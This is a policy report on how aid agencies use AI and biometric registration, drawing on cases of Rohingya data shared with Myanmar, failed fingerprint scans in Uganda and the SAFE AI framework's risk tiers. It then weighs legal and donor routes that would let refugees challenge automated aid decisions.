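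For most volunteers in Sudan, downloading a model would change little by itself. Of the 49 users, 43 worked on a personal phone. Some phones can run a small model without a connection, which would keep names off a company's servers. But small open models have given unstable answers in some crisis languages, and running one on a phone would not help a volunteer who has to hide the phone. A larger model needs a server, which someone has to pay for and repair.

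A university or charity could host an open model for many local groups. If hosting cost $500 a month, 100 groups could share it for $5 each. The groups would depend on the host, but if it treated them badly they could move the same model elsewhere, which users of a closed model can't do. For translating a public report, a free commercial chatbot may still be better, because the company pays for improvements and volunteers have more urgent things to do. The case for a model that local people can inspect, change and move is stronger when the tool handles lists of aid recipients or ranks families for food.

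### Who pays for upkeep

Free software still needs someone to keep it running. In Türkiye, Hugging Face donated computing power and technical help, small donors contributed money, and volunteers gave up sleep. That was enough for an emergency, but people cannot work like that for years. The Red Cross prototype in Cameroon had the same weakness because it had no permanent staff to develop it.

HOT has paid staff and tries to keep its costs down. According to AWS, HOT rents expensive graphics processors for fAIr only while someone is training a model. Nearly all of fAIr's software is open, so another organisation could in principle run it on a different company's computers, but that organisation would need engineers who understand the software. *Sharing your GeoSpatial Models, MLOps Architecture in fAIr* (Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, 2026) describes how HOT has been making it easier for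 outside developers to share their own models through fAIr. This could give users more models to choose from, but someone will have to check that each new one works where people use it.

In Sudan, 47% of respondents disagreed that their groups could afford the devices, internet access or paid versions that AI requires, and 39% agreed. Interviewees put food and other aid before such spending. Ali and colleagues therefore recommend that donors who want volunteers to use AI pay for it without taking money from emergency aid, and respect the choice of those who don't want to use it. They also advise keeping established aid procedures or local knowledge as another basis for decisions when no expert can review AI's answers. A community kitchen, for example, could keep a paper list and consult someone who knows which families have moved.

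## What rights do people have to know, refuse and appeal?

A refugee who needs a registration card to collect food cannot avoid the database behind the card as easily as a volunteer in Sudan can stop using a chatbot they distrust. Agencies usually ask for consent, and UNHCR's data policy requires that people give it freely, which is hard to do when they need the food.

### What the Rohingya agreed to

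In 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees, most of whom had fled a military campaign in Myanmar. Staff recorded each family's place of origin and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services. Bangladesh also planned to send refugees' details to Myanmar, which would decide whom to take back.

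Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 of the refugees. All but one said staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Staff typed their answers into a computer and gave them a receipt in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of those three noticed on the way home that someone had ticked "yes" in the box for sharing his data with Myanmar, though nobody had asked him. The one man staff did ask said yes because he needed the card and didn't think he could get it if he refused.

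UNHCR replied that staff had asked about Myanmar separately, counselled refugees in their own languages and confirmed each family's answer at least twice before anyone signed. It said that families who refused received the same assistance as everyone else.

The two accounts cannot both describe what usually happened. The sample was small, and 21 of the refugees had learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, so they had more reason than most to feel deceived. But Human Rights Watch saw the English-only receipt, and in 2018 UNHCR staff had said publicly that the registration was not linked to repatriation. Knowing how many refugees refused would help to settle the dispute, but UNHCR said only that the vast majority had consented. Refugees were protesting at the time, partly because they feared forced returns, so very few refusals would suggest that people did not feel free to say no.

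Even by UNHCR's account, staff asked people both questions during the same registration. A parent could reasonably fear that the wrong answer about Myanmar would affect the card. Asking months later, when families already had their cards, would have removed much of that pressure.

Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data. The 21 refugees went into hiding in other camps, although Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return. Myanmar is still checking the names. According to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026), its military-backed government had checked 426,545 people by the end of July. It accepted 308,797 as former residents and accused 4,241 of involvement in terrorism. Some of the accused may have given their details in 2018 only to get a ration card.

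UNHCR maintains that it does not share Rohingya refugees' biometric data with Myanmar. That may be literally true, because Bangladesh sent the lists to Myanmar, but it matters little to refugees who passed their data on. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the lists sent from 2019 onwards used non-digital copies of data from the joint registration, including thumbprints.

### Losing food for refusing a scan

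In May 2023 UNHCR announced a compulsory update of biometric records in Nayapara and Kutupalong, two camps where many Rohingya families have lived since the early 1990s. Everyone aged five or over had to give fingerprints and iris scans. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that 300 to 400 families refused and lost their food and cooking fuel. They feared that their data would reach the authorities in Bangladesh or Myanmar. Many refugees also objected that the new cards did not identify them as Rohingya.

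UNHCR recognises people's right to object, but only on "legitimate grounds relating to their situation", according to its statement in Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*. UNHCR reviewed the families' objections itself and found no reason to treat them differently. It says people who remain unverified can still use clinics and schools, but a refugee in Kutupalong told The Diplomat that clinics had turned people away for showing their old documents.

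The families held a sit-in, sent registered letters to three officials and complained to four UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts who can question an agency in public but cannot order it to restore a ration.

UNHCR's main argument is that verification prevents fraud and keeps donors' confidence. The argument has some merit, since a family that registers twice takes food from someone else. But it only justifies checking who people are, and fingerprints are one of several ways to do that. These families had lived in the camps for about 30 years and had older papers. Staff could have checked 400 families by hand, at least while someone outside UNHCR considered the complaint.

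### When the scanner fails in Bidi Bidi

Uganda ran a similar registration in 2018. According to Biometric Update's *Government and UNHCR complete huge biometric refugee registration program in Uganda*, staff enrolled 1.1 million people in eight months, out of an expected 1.4 million, and finished in the Bidi Bidi settlement and one other site. The difference of 300,000 may include people who had left, duplicates in earlier records, and refugees who never managed to enrol. The total therefore doesn't show how much fraud the exercise stopped or how many people it excluded.

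UNHCR then passed the records to WFP for food distributions. A UNHCR spokesperson said in Devex's *Biometric verification to help improve aid to refugees in Uganda* that verification can also add people. In an early round, staff registered 200 more refugees than in the previous count because they included newborn babies.

LSE's policy brief *The Biometrically Verified Food Distribution BVFD Challenge* explains that people can collect food only if they are in the database and their settlement, block and zone match the distribution site. Only people aged 14 or over may collect food for a household, so a 13-year-old who looks after younger siblings has to find someone else to go. The brief recommends lowering the minimum age and updating the database more often.

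In Bidi Bidi, scanners could not read the worn fingerprints of some old people and labourers. A right to refuse would not have helped them, because they wanted the system to recognise them. They and the families who refused in Bangladesh both needed another way to prove who they were, and someone at the distribution site with the authority to hand over the food anyway.

A fallback such as a paper card also makes consent more meaningful. If a family can still get food by showing the card, its agreement to a scan is evidence that it accepts the scan. Without a fallback, it would be more honest for an agency to call the scan a condition of aid and justify it than to present it as a choice.

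### The three tiers of SAFE AI

CDAC Network's SAFE AI framework, launched in May 2026, is the most detailed attempt to turn such concerns into rules for AI. McElhinney and colleagues start from the idea that people have a right to know when automation affects decisions about them, to understand how, and to contest the result. How much an agency must do depends on the risk of the particular use, not on its size.

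The table takes an invented cash programme through the tiers. The agency has 20,000 registered families and enough money for 6,000.

| Version of the tool | Tier | What the agency should do about participation |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises published reports on food prices for staff | 1, baseline | Check whether the summaries could affect families indirectly |
| Ranks the 20,000 families, and caseworkers choose | 2, enhanced | Involve residents in targeted parts of the design, tell people before launch and run a working complaints channel |
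| Selects 6,000 families and texts a refusal to the rest | 3, high-risk | Design the tool together with residents, who have real influence over whether to build it |

Co-design becomes mandatory at Tier 3, which covers tools that directly affect people's access to aid, protection or information. Tier 1 assessments typically take a day or two, but Tier 3 assessments have no fixed length because monitoring continues as long as the tool is in use.

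The line between Tiers 2 and 3 is easy to exploit. Suppose five caseworkers have ten days to review all 20,000 families. Each must review 400 files a day, which leaves about a minute per file over seven hours. The agency could call this human oversight and place the tool in Tier 2, though the caseworkers would have little time to do anything but accept the ranking. McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to choose the higher tier when in doubt, and elsewhere they ask for full co-design whenever a system directly affects people's eligibility. An agency that followed this advice would place the tool in Tier 3, but the agency itself chooses the tier.

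Another way to avoid the framework is not to use AI. Kenya's four food categories may have come from a plain checklist, which can cut off a family's food just as a machine-learning model can.

### One refusal under Tier 3

Suppose the agency builds the third version properly. Before mentioning AI, it asks residents what the problem is and pays them for their time. The agency and residents agree on strict limits, such as never using a family's religion. The contract with the software company lets outsiders audit the tool. A group separate from the project team approves the launch, and the agency reassesses the tool at least every three months.

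The Transparency Card is the main record of all this. It is a form with six sections on the tool's purpose, risks, data, upkeep, community involvement and history. Low-risk tools get a short version that takes less than an hour to fill in. The full version has fields for who is accountable, how people can challenge a decision and whether that route works on the day of launch. Agencies should publish at least a summary before launch and explain the parts that matter to residents in their own languages. McElhinney and colleagues suggest judging the card by whether a front-line worker could share it during an ordinary conversation.

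The father with the injured back, whom the invented refugee formula wrongly refused, would be better off under these rules. He would know that software had scored his family and whom to contact. If many people reported injuries that the tool ignored, the agency should treat this as a reason to review the tool, even if its accuracy figures looked fine. But if the agency rejected his appeal, the framework would give him nobody outside the agency to turn to.

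### Whether residents can really stop a tool

McElhinney and colleagues write that communities should have the authority to pause or stop a Tier 3 system. They also say that an agency should not launch one if residents cannot have real influence over whether the agency builds it and how it works. On paper, this is the veto that the arguments from rights and power call for, and it goes much further than the Antakya label.

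Other parts of the framework weaken the veto. When monitoring finds a problem, McElhinney and colleagues let a senior manager decide whether to continue, adjust the tool, ask the supplier to fix it, pause it or shut it down. They don't explain what happens if residents want to stop and the manager wants to continue. The guidance also lets each agency define how much control communities have and reserve some decisions for itself, as long as it says so. There is also no rule for who can use the veto on behalf of 20,000 families, some of whom would lose their cash if the tool stopped.

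The framework also lists conditions under which agencies should not use AI unless they can fix the problem, such as when a tool would greatly affect people who cannot opt out, for instance because they depend on aid. This applies to almost every tool that selects aid recipients. Taken literally, the rule bars agencies from using such tools unless they first fix the dependence, perhaps by offering a manual route to the same aid. A busy agency is more likely to write down a mitigation and use the tool anyway.

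### No binding force and no outside auditor

McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge the framework's largest gaps: it creates no binding obligations, gives no certificate, and leaves agencies to monitor themselves, approve their own launches and decide whether to continue. They issued a new version in August 2026 that keeps the three tiers, and independent assurance is still the next step.

The case for an outside auditor is strong. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve point out in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that even the most capable agency cannot independently verify its own claims, and they compare aid with aviation, where outside inspectors certify aircraft. UNHCR showed the problem when it judged the Rohingya families' objections to a rule it had made itself.

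They also tell agencies that after a failure, a shared standard changes the question from "Why did you do this?" to "Did you follow the standard?" That would reassure a manager, but it should worry affected people. An agency can follow every step of a standard and still exclude the wrong people, and a family that has lost its food still deserves an answer to the first question. An audit should therefore include a sample of refused families, and its results should not limit anyone's right to appeal.

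### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024), the best-known binding law on AI, treats AI systems as high-risk when public authorities, or others acting for them, use the systems to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Systems that sort emergency calls, set priorities for sending out first responders or triage emergency patients are also high-risk.

Authorities that use such a system must arrange human oversight, tell the people concerned that it is in use, and assess its effects on fundamental rights. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the Act gives residents no right to help design or veto a system, and only suggests that authorities could involve representatives of affected groups when they assess the risks.

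These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, and in 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament both backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Families in Europe may therefore not have these rights until then.

Data protection law is older and in some ways more useful. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can see the data an organisation holds on them and have mistakes corrected. If a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, they can usually give their side, contest the result and have a person review it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as such a decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. The rule may therefore still apply when a caseworker spends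 a minute approving each score.

The GDPR also covers plain formulas, which the AI Act excludes if people wrote all the rules. Consent is doubtful under the GDPR when one side has much more power than the other, as an agency handing out food does. An organisation in that position needs another legal basis for using the data, such as protecting someone's life, and must show that it needs the data for that purpose.

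### Whom the law reaches

Both laws depend heavily on who runs the tool and where:

| Who uses the tool | AI Act, high-risk duties | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A German city, to decide who gets emergency benefits | Yes, once the duties start | Yes |
| A French ambulance service, to rank emergency calls | Yes, once the duties start | Yes |
| A Dutch charity, to select families in Lebanon for its own cash programme | Probably not, as it isn't acting for a public authority | Yes, because the charity is based in the EU |
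| A UN agency, to select refugees in Kenya | No | Not enforceable in practice |

The third row matters because many large charities have offices in Europe. A Syrian in Lebanon who was refused aid by one of these charities could in principle complain to a European data protection authority. But few refused families will know this, and a complaint in a foreign language can take far longer to resolve than a family can go without food.

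UN agencies are harder to challenge in court because a 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it agrees otherwise. The immunity has a sound purpose, since a hostile government could otherwise use its courts to stop aid or seize refugees' files. But it also protects the UN from lawsuits by people it harms. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued in the United States, and an appeals court rejected their case in 2016 because of the immunity.

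The convention also requires the UN to provide another way to settle private disputes, but the UN refused to consider the Haitian victims' claims under that provision. A refugee who lost a month's food because of a bad formula would have little reason to expect better treatment.

Host governments have no such protection in their own courts. Kenya and Uganda both passed data protection laws in 2019 that let people challenge some fully automated decisions. In Kenya, a government ministry led the registration behind the four food categories, so a refugee might have a claim against the ministry even though they can't bring one against WFP. But a refugee may be afraid to sue the government that decides whether they can stay.

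### What one person can overturn at three agencies

People whom the courts do not protect depend mostly on the agencies' own rules. A good test of these rules is whether an affected person can use them to stop or overturn a decision. A family can learn more about this from an agency's procedures for personal data and appeals than from a general statement of AI principles.

| Agency | What a person can do | Who decides | What remains out of reach |
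|---|---|---|---|
| UNHCR | Object to the use of their data | UNHCR | Keeping food aid after refusing verification, unless UNHCR finds a special risk |
| WFP, jointly with UNHCR | Appeal against the category their household is in | The agencies and their partners | The criteria themselves |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Return or destroy the card that holds their biometric data | The person | A guarantee of aid without some other proof of identity |

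Appeals to WFP and UNHCR can help individual households a good deal, since most appeals in Rwanda succeeded. But these appeals only cover whether the agency applied its rule correctly. Refugees who think the rule itself is wrong can complain, though the agency can still keep it.

The Red Cross comparison covers only the ICRC, which works mainly in wars and has legal immunities in many countries. National societies, such as the Netherlands Red Cross, generally have to obey their own country's law. The ICRC's 2019 biometrics policy allows it to use biometric data in aid distributions only if the data stay on something the person keeps, such as a card, so the ICRC holds no central copy that a government could demand. Under such a system, Bangladesh could not have obtained a thumbprint from the agency to send to Myanmar.

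This protection is built into the system's design, so it does not depend on how generously an official treats an objection. However, people lose cards, and an agency without a central database will find it harder to catch someone who registers twice. The ICRC evidently thinks the protection is worth these drawbacks. UNHCR has to register whole populations, often together with governments, so it could not easily use the same system for everything, but it could use it for food distributions.

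### Making promises enforceable

Aid agencies risk much less by ignoring refugees than by ignoring donors. McElhinney and colleagues therefore want donors to ask about AI at every stage of a grant, from the proposal to the final evaluation. If a tool does harm and the agency has no adequate response, the donor could demand one as a condition of further funding or require the agency to shut the tool down.

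Donors already have this kind of influence, though it has often favoured tighter controls on recipients. UNHCR gave donor confidence as one reason for requiring fingerprints. A donor that wants proof that food reaches the right people could also require a manual alternative for anyone who cannot or will not use a scanner.

The largest gap is in pooled funds, which combine several donors' money, like the two behind the flood trigger in Adamawa. McElhinney and colleagues report that these funds currently carry no conditions on AI. A condition in Adamawa could have required a way for families missing from the register to report that they had been left out. In their foreword to the framework, two British aid officials call on other donors to align with it but do not promise that Britain's own grants will depend on it.

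Donor conditions make the agency answer to the donor, who may care more about fraud than about a refugee's objections. If the agency breaks the conditions and the donor withholds money, the people the conditions were meant to protect may lose their food. It would be better for the donor to withhold payment for the software, or to spend the money on an outside reviewer.

A participation ledger, which is a public version of the list of requests and responses that a co-design team should keep, would help donors and residents check what a consultation changed. The full Transparency Card asks how affected people took part but allows only 100 words for the answer. A ledger for the invented cash programme might look like this:

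| Request from residents | Response | Reason | Who can reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count injuries that prevent work | Accepted | Home visits found many such cases | Any household, by appeal |
| Give every family the same amount | Refused | The agency wants to give the poorest more | The residents' panel, within 30 days |
| Don't use phone records | Accepted | Many women share a phone | Nobody without the panel's agreement |

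The last column does the most to make a promise enforceable, because without it an agency could refuse every request and still publish an accurate ledger. The entries should not identify anyone, because a record of who criticised a camp authority could put people in danger.

An agency could promise in its grant agreement to accept an outside panel's decisions on individual food and cash cases. A UN agency can do this without giving up its immunity in general, since the 1946 convention already calls for it to settle private claims. The panel would need members whom the agency cannot dismiss, a short deadline and the power to order a payment. Aid should continue until the panel decides.

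### Is there money for this?

Spending on panels and workshops is hard to defend while agencies are cutting rations. By April 2026, programmes for the Rohingya had received only 19% of the money they needed for the year, according to Michigan Public's *Food assistance slashed for hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees* (2026). When WFP cut the monthly ration to $8 per person in 2023, 90% of people in the camps could not afford an adequate diet. At the later rate of $12, a panel at $30,000 a month would cost as much as rations for 2,500 people.

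That is a serious objection to requiring an expensive panel for every small tool, but a much weaker one to safeguards for the few tools that decide who gets food. The tiers exist to separate these cases. Some safeguards also cost very little. If the 400 families who refused the scan had five members each, feeding them would have cost about $24,000 a month at $12 per person, but the agencies would have spent the same amount if the families had agreed. The extra cost was checking their papers by hand, plus any fraud that the check missed.

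Agencies should also include safeguards in the cost of the tool. A practitioner quoted by McElhinney and colleagues says that AI's costs are usually very high at the beginning and that any benefits come later. If a targeting model saves $200,000 a year but a fair appeals system for it costs $250,000, the model does not save money. The agency would appear to save money only by leaving wrongly refused families to bear the losses. A simpler rule that needs fewer appeals would be cheaper.
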